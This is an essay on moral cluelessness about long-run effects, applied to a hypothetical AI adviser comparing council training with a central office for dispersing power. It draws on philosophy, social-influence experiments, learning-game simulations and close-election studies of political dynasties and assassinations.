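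A training course that keeps forty councillors in the region out on Tuesday evenings would soon change which children are born. The oldest of these children would be about 29 in year thirty, so almost everyone with a realistic chance of leading the government by then was already alive when the region chose its project. Until then, the choice affects who holds power mainly by changing which living people meet, move away or win a close vote. By year sixty, most candidates in their fifties would be different people depending on which project the region chose.

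An action that changes who is born doesn't necessarily change how concentrated power becomes. Shiller points out that Lenman also needs the premise that a generation of different people makes for a very different society. If those people behaved in much the same way as the people they replaced, history could keep its general shape. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists a similar reply, that perhaps the Holocaust did not depend on Hitler's birth. Only historical evidence can show how much depends on particular leaders.

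Hájek (2024) raises a more basic doubt in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. He thinks there is usually no fact about what a rejected option would have led to. If the world contains real chance, there is no fact about which ticket would have won a lottery that was never held. Even in a deterministic world, the phrase "if the region had built the office" leaves open when work would have begun and whom the office would have hired, and later history may depend on such details. On this view, it isn't true that a banker's son, or anyone else in particular, would have governed. The actual difference between the projects would then often be undefined. The expected difference doesn't depend on such facts, because it compares two probability distributions.

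### Why the unforeseen effects do not cancel out

One answer to Lenman is that an action's effects die down like ripples on a pond. The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested this in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart took it up in 1973. Greaves rejects it because each changed birth leads to others, so the number of people affected rises from one generation to the next. Another answer is that the unforeseen effects are large but the good ones cancel out the bad. The economist Tyler Cowen has defended this view for important actions.

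Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show that this is false of actual differences. Suppose an action has n independent unforeseen effects, each one unit in size and equally likely to be good or bad. Their total is zero on average, but its average size, ignoring its sign, is about √(2n/π) when n is large, which is about 8 units for 100 effects and 80 units for 10,000. If the action also has one foreseen benefit of one unit, 10,000 unforeseen effects make the overall result negative in 49.6% of cases. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will in fact turn out better than another.

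The two-state model of regional politics gives a similar result. Training's expected advantage adds up to only 2 extra years of dispersed power. If chance events are independent in the two histories, the actual difference in years of dispersed power has a standard deviation of about 40 years over the first century and about 135 years over the first thousand. The chance that training leads to more years of dispersed power over that millennium is then only about 51%.

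This growth applies to totals over many years. In any one year, power in the model is either dispersed or concentrated, so the difference between the histories has a fixed maximum.

### Greaves's reply

Greaves answers Lenman by comparing expected consequences instead of actual ones. Holding the training course could lead, through a long series of chance meetings and births, to a murderous dictator in the next century. It is exactly as plausible that the dictator would come to power because the region did not hold the course. Let p be the probability of the first possibility, q the probability of the second and D the harm the dictator would do. Together, the two possibilities contribute (q − p) × D to the expected difference in favour of training. If p and q are equal, this contribution is zero, however large D is, and the foreseeable effects determine which option is better.

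This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected such principles, and many philosophers agree with him, because the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf. The probability that its cover is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one fifth if they are "red", "green", "blue", "yellow" and "any other colour". Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that people who adopt an indifference principle normally confuse risk, where one knows the probabilities, with uncertainty, where one doesn't.

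Greaves replies that the paradox refutes only a fully general principle. Doctors and statisticians rely on restricted versions whenever they start analysing a medical trial with probabilities that favour no particular result. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions. Her reply still seems convincing in the dictator case, because the adviser needs to judge only that a dictator is equally likely with or without the course, and that judgement holds even if someone divides up the possibilities differently. The adviser doesn't need to know how likely a dictator is.

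Lenman also objected that an expected value of zero can mean either that an act will change nothing important or that its effects will be huge but in an unknown direction. He thought it sophistry to treat these cases alike. The cases do differ in practice, because only the second gives us a reason to look for more information. If none is available, however, our ignorance doesn't favour either option.

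Shiller supports Greaves's conclusion with an argument about chance. If chance events are common, every act leaves open an enormous number of possible futures. Two very large random samples from the same population have nearly the same make-up, and Shiller argues that the sets of futures left open by two everyday acts resemble each other in the same way. Hitler could be born only if Richard spared Angie, but the twentieth century was probably about as likely to produce someone like Hitler whatever Richard did.

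Shiller also argues that an early bias fades if later events can reverse it, just as the initial gap fades in the two-state model. The conclusion covers only routine acts, and Shiller accepts that some actions have a lasting tendency. A project designed to change how a region governs itself might be one of them.

Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, answers Lenman with the statistical argument that people can have good reason to believe a pattern of action tends to have better consequences, even if they can't trace the consequences of a single act. An adviser could therefore learn something from the average results of training councils in many regions without being able to predict the result in its own region.

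If Greaves is right, the adviser can ignore the course timetable's effects on births, chance meetings between future rivals and who arrives late for a vote. These effects can change who governs, but they give the adviser no reason to think one project is more likely than the other to lead to dispersed power.

### Opposed reasons

Greaves does not think this reply works everywhere. She calls cluelessness complex when three conditions hold for a pair of options:

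1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first option would systematically tend to be substantially better.
2. There are some reasons to think the same of the second option.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators mostly count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Greaves also mentions a political worry, raised by Emily Clough in 2015, that if outsiders pay for front-line health services, governments may provide less themselves and citizens may demand less of them.

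Clough's worry applies to the region too. If an AI adviser supplies the councils with expertise, residents may stop expecting their own representatives to have any. Training council members to read a budget and know their legal powers may enable them to resist a governor who tries to take over the towns, but they could also use those skills to steer contracts to friends, keep newcomers out and become a local elite. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives extra weight to the people with least power, so the rise of a local elite could lower it even if nobody in the capital gained anything.

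The central office raises a similar conflict. Better information would help a governor control the towns, but it might also expose local bosses whom nobody could otherwise challenge.

The adviser can't cancel these possibilities out as it did with the two dictator stories, because trained officials resist a governor and entrench themselves through different mechanisms, and the evidence on how often they do each is different. Finding the arguments inconclusive is no reason to conclude that the probabilities are exactly equal. Greaves notes that complex cases are everywhere, from decisions about war and taxes to choosing a career. Most people live with them without much distress, and she leaves open how deep the problem is.

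### Where to draw the line

Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes. Acts whose distant effects are perfectly symmetrical are hard to find. Friederich (2025) observes in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that a person who helps an old lady across the road is more likely to be her friend five years later, or to have fallen in love with her son. Greaves could call these effects foreseeable, since she uses the word for any effect whose probability the choice alters in a definite way. But then even a trivial act has foreseeable effects years later, which makes simple cases harder to distinguish from complex ones.

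Friederich proposes a looser test, under which cluelessness is simple if there is no reason to think that either option's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than the other's. Small differences in probability then don't matter unless they clearly favour one side.

Friederich then connects the distinction to how sensitive causal links are. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the background conditions would break it, and insensitive if it would survive many such changes. Pressing a light switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather or people's moods. By contrast, suppose a traffic delay leads two people to meet and have a child, Max. Max's existence depends on the delay, but also on countless other details of that day. Friederich argues that simple cluelessness typically involves sensitive links, while complex cluelessness typically involves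 several fairly insensitive ones that work against each other.

There are exceptions. A traveller who must catch a boat comes to a fork in the road with no signpost. Only one road leads to the harbour, and it does so reliably, which makes the causal link insensitive. But the traveller has no reason to prefer either road, so the cluelessness is simple. Friederich also accepts that sensitivity is a matter of degree.

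This approach helps researchers decide what to investigate. An insensitive link operates under many conditions, so they can look for it in more than one place. They could not study in this way whether one particular meeting will lead to the birth of a tyrant. According to Friederich, the charity evaluator GiveWell examined four possible harms of distributing bed nets, including insecticide resistance and damage to local markets, and found none likely to outweigh the benefits. Similarly, if trained councils tend to become local elites, the tendency should show up in other regions that have trained them.

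Sensitivity alone doesn't make an effect symmetrical. If a training project made council elections much closer, each result would depend more on chance, but faster turnover of council members would be a predictable effect of the project.

Friederich is less optimistic about projects that aim directly at the distant future, because they often involve several opposing mechanisms and there is little past experience to learn from. For instance, research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might lead to lower temperatures, or it might weaken efforts to cut emissions and lead to higher ones. Even a small trial could raise temperatures in this way. The council projects may be easier to judge, since local governments have long existed, but few studies can follow a training programme for thirty years.

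### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that, in complex cases, a reasonable person should not settle on a single probability. In an example Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is one third, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two thirds, and nothing in the description favours a particular figure.

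A person with imprecise probabilities has a set of probability functions, each of which the evidence permits. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) combines such sets with the maximality rule, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected value according to every function in the set. An option is permissible unless some alternative is preferred to it.

Suppose, in the council example, that the chance of dispersed power in year thirty is 50% with the office. With training, it is 70% if trained councils generally resist capture and 40% if they generally become local elites. If e is the probability that they become local elites, the chance of dispersed power with training is (70 − 30e)%. Dispersed power scores 1.0 and concentrated power 0.68, as before.

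| Probability e that trained councils become local elites | Chance of dispersed power with training | Expected score with training | Expected score with the office | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.885 | 0.840 | +0.045 |
| 1/3 | 60% | 0.872 | 0.840 | +0.032 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 46% | 0.827 | 0.840 | −0.013 |

If every value of e from 0.2 to 0.8 is admissible, neither project is better under all of them, so the maximality rule permits both. The 60% chance assumed in the first version of the example corresponds to e = 1/3, which is only one of the admissible values.

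The projects are not tied, because a small bonus to one would not decide between them. If the office also brought a guaranteed benefit worth 0.01 on the same scale, the difference would run from +0.035 to −0.023, and we still couldn't say which project is better.

A range of probabilities doesn't always lead to this result. If studies of other regions showed that e was no higher than 0.6, training would be the better option under every admissible function. The adviser needs evidence that rules out values of e above two thirds, not a precise estimate.

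Mogensen believes that evidence about the very long term is too weak to do this. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, and argues that a person who wants to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity. Either donation might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and nobody knows in which direction. So much depends on extinction that even a tiny change in its probability can outweigh the lives that the malaria charity saves.

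Lock-in can play the same role for power. Suppose training changes the chance that the region ends up with permanently concentrated rather than permanently dispersed power by a tenth of a percentage point, but the adviser can't tell in which direction. Over ten thousand years, that is 10 expected years of dispersed power gained or lost, compared with 2 from training's temporary effect in the two-state model. How much this matters to the adviser depends on its evaluation horizon and discount factor.

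Mogensen admits that he can't prove that the admissible probabilities must be spread so widely. There is no accepted theory of how wide the set should be for a given body of evidence, so he appeals to intuition. He also illustrates an awkward consequence of the maximality rule with a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the admissible probabilities of the event run from 20% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value under some of them, and the rule permits a person to decline first one and then the other. An adviser that judged projects one at a time could miss certain gains in the same way.

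The standard alternative is to assign a single probability to each possibility and choose the option with the best expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response to complex cluelessness and says it may be correct. Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, keeps single probabilities but treats them as fragile, meaning that further evidence or thought could easily change them.

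An adviser that followed Lewis might put e at one third, recommend training and still regard the estimate as shaky. It could also calculate the value of better evidence. If it could learn before choosing whether trained councils become elites, it would recommend the office if they do and training otherwise, which would raise the expected score from 0.872 to 0.883. That gain of 0.011 is about a third of training's current advantage over the office, so a modest delay for research could be worthwhile.

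Heitzig and Potham's formulas use one probability for each possible next state, so they always produce a single ranking. A developer who accepted Mogensen's view would have to run the calculation with many world models and check whether the same project ranked first in all of them.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Even a set of probability functions covers only the outcomes that someone has listed. An adviser that compared the two projects over thirty years in 1985 would not have listed social media or smartphones, both of which changed how governments watch citizens and how citizens organise. Philosophers call this unawareness. Joe Roussos and Anthony DiGiovanni have each argued that it is a serious problem for anyone choosing actions by their effects on the far future. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes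 the related argument that Mogensen understates how uncertain people should be because he leaves out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much unawareness could affect the comparison. Suppose there is a 20% chance, under either project, that something outside the model determines how power is spread in year thirty, and that training has its advantage of 0.032 in the other 80% of cases. Training then remains better overall unless the unlisted outcomes favour the office by more than 0.128 on average, which would require a 40-point difference in the chance of dispersed power. If the chance of something outside the model is 60%, a difference of about 7 points in the office's favour is enough to reverse the ranking. A sceptic will object that nobody can justify either the 20% or the 60%.

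One reply is to apply the principle of indifference again. Nothing the adviser knows connects the unlisted outcomes with one project more than with the other, so they should not affect the choice. This reply is less convincing here than it was for the dictator, because Greaves could state a story and its exact counterpart, but nobody can do that for an outcome nobody has conceived of. The omissions may also be uneven. Modellers who know the capital better than the villages will probably overlook more of what could happen in the villages.

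A more practical reply is to learn from past surprises. Historians could examine whether unforeseen developments tended to concentrate power or disperse it, and whether regions with strong councils coped better. The results would help only if future surprises resemble past ones, and advanced AI is an obvious reason to doubt this.

One could also prefer whatever leaves people best able to respond to a surprise. Human power is a natural measure of this because it covers a wide range of goals without requiring a guess about which ones people will need to pursue. But either project might do well on this measure. Trained councils could try different responses in many towns, and if one response failed, towns could copy a better one. A central office could notice the problem sooner and organise a response for the whole region, if whoever controlled it wanted to.

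## Experiments and simulations that repeat the same social process

The adviser can ignore who will govern in year thirty and still compare the two projects only if the concentration of power is easier to foresee than the identity of power-holders. Nobody can rerun the region's history to test this, but researchers can run some smaller social processes many times from the same start. They can check whether the same winners emerge each time and whether the degree of inequality is similar.

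### An artificial music market

The best-known study of this kind is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. They ran two successive experiments with 14,341 participants in total, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. In each experiment, a fifth of the visitors were in an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in these worlds also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so each experiment repeated the same market process eight times.

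In both experiments, a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because every world had the same songs and the groups were indistinguishable, more information about the songs or the groups could not have removed this variation.

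Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has all of them.

The first experiment's menu showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second experiment's menu listed them in one column with the most downloaded at the top, and a visitor's chance of listening to the leading song rose from about 20% to almost 50%. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares these results with those of a third experiment on an older and more international group.

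| | Random order | Sorted by popularity | Sorted, different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 | 2,930 |
| Worlds with social influence | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient in those worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 | Similar to the previous column |
| Correlation of songs' average ranks with those in the middle column | 0.93 | – | 0.52 |

Sorting the menu made the market much more unequal but hardly changed which songs did well on average. Having older visitors instead of mostly young ones changed which songs did well but left inequality about the same. For example, "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with the sorted menu and mostly young visitors, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older visitors.

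Every world with the sorted menu was more unequal than every world with the random one. This is encouraging for the adviser, because changing the menu had a predictable effect on concentration even though individual songs' success varied. The sorted menu also increased the variation between worlds by about 50%, though this falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The comparison is imperfect because the two menus ran one after the other and the mix of visitors differed, with women making up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second.

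### Whether an early lead lasts

The most popular song varied less between worlds than the usual summaries of this experiment suggest. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and found that the same song came first in seven of the eight worlds with the sorted menu. In the eighth, a song that wasn't especially popular elsewhere beat it.

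He also split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. With the random menu, the average correlation between a world's ranking and that of the independent group rose from 0.63 to 0.78. It would have risen to about 0.79 if people had ignored one another's choices in the later half. With the sorted menu, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 if people had ignored one another's choices, and the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds. The worlds were mostly moving towards the same ranking when the experiments ended.

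Salganik and Watts concluded that a longer run would probably not have changed their results much, since their measure of unpredictability had levelled off. But that measure counts every download since the start, so early choices stay in the total even if later visitors no longer follow them. This may explain much of the disagreement.

Van de Rijt's explanation is that a lead shrinks if newcomers choose the leading option less often than their predecessors did. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first hundred choose it. If the next hundred give equal weight to their own tastes and the earlier choices, 55% of them choose A, and its overall share falls to 75%. Of the hundred after that, 45% choose A, so its share falls again, though more slowly than it would without social influence.

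In a 2008 experiment, Salganik and Watts swapped the download counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared least popular, and so on down the list. Van de Rijt looked at the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap favoured the worse song. In every pair, the better song then gained on the worse one. He also ran a new experiment with seven choices between two options, giving the less preferred option a false early lead each time. With enough participants for the choices to settle, the preferred option took a lasting lead in every trial.

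### Party positions on new issues

Early luck can last longer in politics. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with a total of 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. Each experiment had ten worlds of about 230 people, who gave their opinions on unfamiliar issues such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Participants in eight of the worlds could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, while those in the other two could not.

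The first experiment took the form of a survey with 20 statements. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' rates of agreement was 29 percentage points with social influence and about 10 without it. Yet the parties' positions varied from world to world. Democrats supported a statement about students' character in one world and Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the sides were reversed. Such reversals happened on 13 of the 20 issues. Across all pairs of worlds with social influence, the party more likely to agree was different 49% of the time, about as often as if each world had tossed a coin. (The count of 13 presumably leaves out small gaps, since the two figures could not otherwise both be right.)

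The worlds also differed in which opinions went together. On average, the correlations between issues in one world explained only 3% of the variation in those correlations in another.

The first ten people to answer had a large influence, like the first rioters in Granovetter's crowd. The gap between the parties among these ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The positions people took without social influence were a weaker predictor. Macy and colleagues give that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

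In the second experiment, participants chose an explanation for the parties' positions, then tried to win $100 by predicting which party would favour each statement. This seems to have drawn their attention to the issue itself. The correlation with the first ten answers fell to 0.42, while the correlation with positions taken without influence was 0.69. Some results still differed between worlds.

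Macy and colleagues checked whether the worlds grew more alike over time, as van de Rijt had found in the music market, and saw no sign of it in either experiment. They attribute this to participants seeing only which party was ahead. A Democrat who broke with the party changed nothing for later participants unless that one answer changed which party was ahead. In the music market, by contrast, each download of an unpopular song slightly raised the count that the next visitor saw.

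In *The marginal majority effect* (2024), Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues describe a more general condition. In several experiments, an option's chance of being chosen jumped once it became slightly more popular than its rival. If the jump was larger than the effect of the difference in quality, the worse option could stay ahead permanently. Otherwise, the better option usually ended up ahead. Elections also have a sharp threshold, since a party with 51% of the seats can govern and one with 49% may have no say. Early luck may therefore last longer in politics than in a music chart, though these experiments did not involve elections.

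Suppose local councils became a party issue in the region. The adviser might foresee that the parties would divide sharply without knowing which one would defend the councils. It would then have to average over both possibilities, which requires knowing roughly how each party would behave in office.

### Players who learn from one another

Unlike people in the music market, political rivals have reason to outwit each other. Simulations of repeated games show what can happen when each player keeps adjusting to the others.

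Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players of rock–paper–scissors who gradually favour the moves that have served them well. The game was zero-sum, so one player's gain was always the other's loss. Even in this game, learning could be chaotic, with the players' habits following either a simple path or a complicated one that never settled, depending on where they started.

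Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players 50 moves each and drew the payoffs at random, then kept them fixed. Each player has a score Q for every move and updates it after every round:

Q(next) = (1 − α) × Q(now) + the payoff the move would have brought on average

Players choose each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ). The parameter α is the rate at which players forget, and β is how strongly they favour high-scoring moves. The updating is deterministic, so any unpredictability comes from the learning itself.

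The outcome depended on how long the players' memories were and how much their interests conflicted. In zero-sum games with short memories, the players usually settled into fixed habits. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, their behaviour was often chaotic, and a move could be common for a while and then almost disappear. With long memories and aligned interests, the players settled, but into one of many possible outcomes.

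More players make a single stable outcome less likely. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated the boundary for games with very many moves. If the payoffs of p players are unrelated, learning settles on a unique outcome only if

α/β > √(e × (p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. Take β = 0.01. Two players fail to settle on a unique outcome if a past payoff takes more than about 42 rounds to lose half its influence. For ten players the limit is about 14 rounds, and for a hundred it is about 4. In zero-sum games, two players become chaotic only as forgetting approaches zero, whereas three or more can do so even if they forget at a moderate rate.

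The effects of small differences therefore depend on whether players' interests conflict or align. Sanders and colleagues never found more than one long-run pattern in a game whose players kept changing their behaviour. A small push in such a game would change what happens on a given date, but probably not how often each kind of situation occurs in the long run. When interests align and there are several stable outcomes, a push at the start can permanently determine which one the players reach. For example, if towns in the region all benefit from using the same system of local government, the system a few adopt early may become permanent for all of them.

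The adviser can learn less about inequality from these simulations than from the music market. The researchers tracked the players' strategies and total payoffs, and did not focus on how evenly players shared them. The results for large groups come from theory, because the number of payoffs grows too fast to simulate. A game with ten players and ten moves each needs a hundred billion payoffs, and the comparison with simulations stopped at five players with four moves each. Real political payoffs also aren't random, because laws and constitutions shape them, often to make behaviour more predictable.

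### Simulated societies

Eight reruns are enough to detect an effect as large as that of the sorted menu, but the adviser is looking for a smaller one, such as the 10-point difference in the chance of dispersed power in the council example. With eight reruns of each project, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 200 reruns of each.

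No experiment with human participants could repeat thirty years of politics that often, but a simulated society in which a language model controls each agent could in principle. Researchers could assign the agents roles as councillors, residents and officials, start every run from the same written description, and change a single remark in half of the runs. This would show how far a small difference spreads under a particular set of rules, and whether a change to the rules has the same average effect despite that spread.

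However, the agents might behave differently from people in ways that affect this result. Language models generate text partly at random, and if the experimenter sets the randomness low, the runs could agree even if repeated runs of a real society would differ. If all the agents use the same model, they also share its tendencies, so the group may lack the few unusual members who would start a riot or refuse to follow a majority. Agents in a re-enactment of a real revolution may repeat what the model learned about it in training.

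A useful first check would be to have such agents repeat the music market or the party experiment. If their worlds varied about as much as the human ones and responded the same way to a change of menu, the agents would be a reasonable stand-in for people choosing songs or answering surveys. That still wouldn't justify using them to estimate how often a governor dissolves local councils.

### What the experiments leave out

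The human participants had very little at stake. The median visitor to the music site listened to one song and downloaded none. The music experiments with eight worlds lasted 69 and 83 days, and Macy and colleagues recruited their participants over four weeks. People in the party experiments could not talk to each other and saw no campaigns or news reports. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which would make the winners there harder to predict than in their experiment.

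The music market differs most from politics in that winning gave a band no power over the rest of the competition. A popular song got a better place on the menu, but the band could not remove its rivals from the site or stop the counting. A governor may be able to do the equivalent by banning parties or postponing elections. Van de Rijt limits his claim about self-correction to settings where everyone can still find the less popular option, its value does not depend on how many others choose it, and nobody punishes people for choosing it. Governments often violate all three conditions, so the fading of early leads in the music market is weak evidence that early advantages in politics fade too.

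Regular elections, term limits and courts can also weaken an early advantage by giving losers further chances, which the experiments did not provide either. How long an early advantage lasts in a real region depends on which of these forces is stronger. The experiments measure time in downloads, answers and rounds of a game, and they give no way to convert these into the yearly switching rates that the two-state model needs.

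## Historical evidence on how long chance events affect who holds power

Historical records cover real contests for office over decades or centuries, so researchers can use them to measure how many years an advantage lasts. The main difficulty is separating an action's effects from the circumstances that led to it. A region that trained its councils thirty years ago may have done so because power there was already dispersed. It would then differ from other regions today even if the training had no effect.

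### How chance can replace an experiment

Economists and political scientists study long-run effects on who holds power by looking for cases that chance decided. Suppose 400 regional parliaments once voted on a training programme, and one or two members decided every vote. In some regions a supporter was ill, and in others an opponent missed a train. Half of the regions adopted the programme. Illnesses and late trains have nothing to do with how a region governs itself, so the two groups of 200 were alike on average before the vote, as they would be in a randomised experiment that no researcher could run. If power is dispersed in 60% of the adopting regions thirty years later and in 50% of the others, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.

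This result doesn't require predicting any of the 400 histories. The elections, deaths and scandals in the thirty years after the vote probably affected each region's distribution of power far more than the programme did, but they affected both halves alike. Greaves's random-walk argument was about the sum of n independent chance effects, which grows in proportion to √n. An average divides that sum by n, so its chance component shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

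The result is an estimate of the expected difference for cases like those in the sample. It doesn't identify the regions in which the programme mattered, and it may not hold where the vote wasn't close.

### Assassination attempts

Fog kept Adolf Hitler from flying home from Munich on 8 November 1939, so he ended a speech early to catch a train. Thirteen minutes after he left the hall, a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

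Luck of this kind often decides whether an attempt on a leader's life succeeds. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this in *Hit or Miss* (2009), for which they collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. They compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, counting only those in which someone actually fired a weapon or set off a bomb. Comparing countries with and without such attempts would have been misleading, because assassins tend to strike in troubled times.

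A move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely when an assassination attempt killed an autocrat than when the autocrat survived. Later changes of leader were also about 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures, such as an election, rather than a coup or other irregular means. These effects were still present ten years later. In democracies, the leader's death made no clear difference to institutions.

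Ten years is a third of the way to T. If a gap of 13 points shrank by 5% a year, as in the two-state model, it would be 8 points after ten years and 3 points after thirty. With only 59 deaths, some of them in democracies, it is hard to tell a gap that fades at this rate from one that doesn't fade at all. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the deaths and how much from the escapes, since a leader who survives may use the attack as a reason to arrest opponents.

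Jones and Olken conclude that minor accidents can greatly change history. But fog over an airfield, like Park's butterfly, has almost no expected effect on democracy, whereas an autocrat's death seems to have one. In Friederich's terms, the link from the weather to the death is sensitive, and the link from the death to the country's institutions is less so.

In a 2005 paper, Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident. They found that economic growth often changed after such deaths, mainly in autocracies. They tested for unusually large changes in either direction, so their findings support Lenman's assumption that a great deal can depend on particular people, but give no reason to expect the next leader to be better or worse than the last.

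### Political families in the United States

The Breckinridge family placed 17 members in the US Congress between 1789 and 1978. Such families may owe their success to inherited talent, or to the advantages that earlier members gained from holding office. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009), in *Political Dynasties*, tried to separate the two explanations. They use "political capital" for anything that helps a person win office, from ability to a well-known name, and assume that an heir's capital depends on the predecessor's capital and on the power the predecessor held:

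heir's capital = δ × predecessor's capital + γ × predecessor's power

Here δ measures what a family passes on regardless of election results, and γ measures what holding office adds. A simple comparison of more and less powerful families combines the two as δ + βγ, where β is the effect of capital on power, so power could run in families even if γ were zero.

In the raw data, 9.5% of members who served more than one term later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 6.9% of those who served only one. To isolate γ, Dal Bó and colleagues compared House members who won or lost their first re-election bid by less than 2.5% of the vote. Of the 267 narrow winners, 8.2% (about 22 people) later had a relative in Congress, compared with 3.6% (about 9 people) of the 253 narrow losers. The gap of 4.7 points has a standard error of 2.1. Widening the margin to 5% doubles the number of members and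 gives figures of 7.8% and 4.0%.

Some of the losers later returned to Congress, so the gap understates the effect of longer service. Allowing for this, and using races with margins of up to 25%, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that serving more than one term adds about 6 percentage points to the chance that a member's relative later enters Congress. Among members who served a single term, that chance was 5.8%.

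They then used the re-election rate of party colleagues as the source of luck, because a member of Congress is more likely to survive an election if the party does well in that state and year, regardless of the member's own family. This second method gave an estimate of 5.5 points. When they counted only relatives who entered Congress at least ten years after the re-election, the estimate was 6.4 points. That estimate has a standard error of 3.4, however, so the evidence for an effect ten or more years later is weaker than the evidence that there is some effect.

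More than nine in ten of the narrow winners never had a relative follow them. Someone who heard of a narrow win in 1880 should still have thought a dynasty unlikely, but could have put its probability at about 8% instead of 4%.

This is an expected difference in who holds power, which Heitzig and Potham's aggregate measure doesn't capture. The winner's family gains a chance of future office that the loser's family doesn't, while the number of seats in Congress stays the same. But if γ is above zero, office also tends to stay within fewer families than it otherwise would, so anything that changes γ could affect how concentrated power is.

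Party competition may make political dynasties less common. Members of Congress who had a relative serve before them were rarer in states where the two main parties were evenly matched. Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that perfectly even competition everywhere would be associated with 4.7% of members having such a relative, compared with the actual 7.7%. This estimate is based on a correlation, so something else about competitive states may explain the difference.

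### Whether narrow winners and losers are alike

The advantage seems to be greater in the Philippines. Querubin (2016), in *Family and Politics*, found that candidates who barely won their first election were about five times as likely to have a relative in office later as candidates who barely lost and never served. His first estimate, in 2010, was four times. He argues that incumbents use their office and public money to help relatives who run while the incumbent is still in power.

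The comparison leaves out narrow losers who later won office. If they came from the stronger families, the remaining losers are an unusually weak group, and the ratio overstates the effect of winning.

Using data on mayors and mayoral candidates from 1998 to 2012, *Dynasties and the Political Budget Cycle* (Daniele and Vertier, 2016) reports that political families perpetuate their power in Italian local politics. In Argentina, where chance decided which legislators received longer terms, Martín Rossi found that longer service made a legislator more likely to have relatives in Congress later. But Brenda van Coppenolle found in 2017 that narrowly winning a seat in the UK House of Commons did not make a candidate's relatives more likely to follow them.

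The close-election studies all assume that chance separates narrow winners from narrow losers. Sonnet (2020), in *Essays on Dynastic Politics and Political Participation*, tested this with election records from Japan, the Philippines, Pakistan and the United States. On average, winners of very close elections were about 6 percentage points more likely than losers to belong to the family of a previously elected politician. Some of the later success of winners' families could therefore come from connections they already had. Sonnet calculates that a bias of this size would reduce the main estimate to a quarter of its original size in 9% to 40% of the leading papers that use the method.

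A difference between winners and losers in earlier family ties to Congress would probably not explain the American result. In Dal Bó and colleagues' data, members who already had a relative in Congress were 7.6 percentage points more likely than others to have a relative enter later. If the share of such members had been 6 percentage points higher among winners than among losers, the resulting gap would be 0.06 × 7.6, or about 0.5 points, compared with the 4.7 points that Dal Bó and colleagues found. In any case, they excluded members with earlier relatives in Congress from this comparison.

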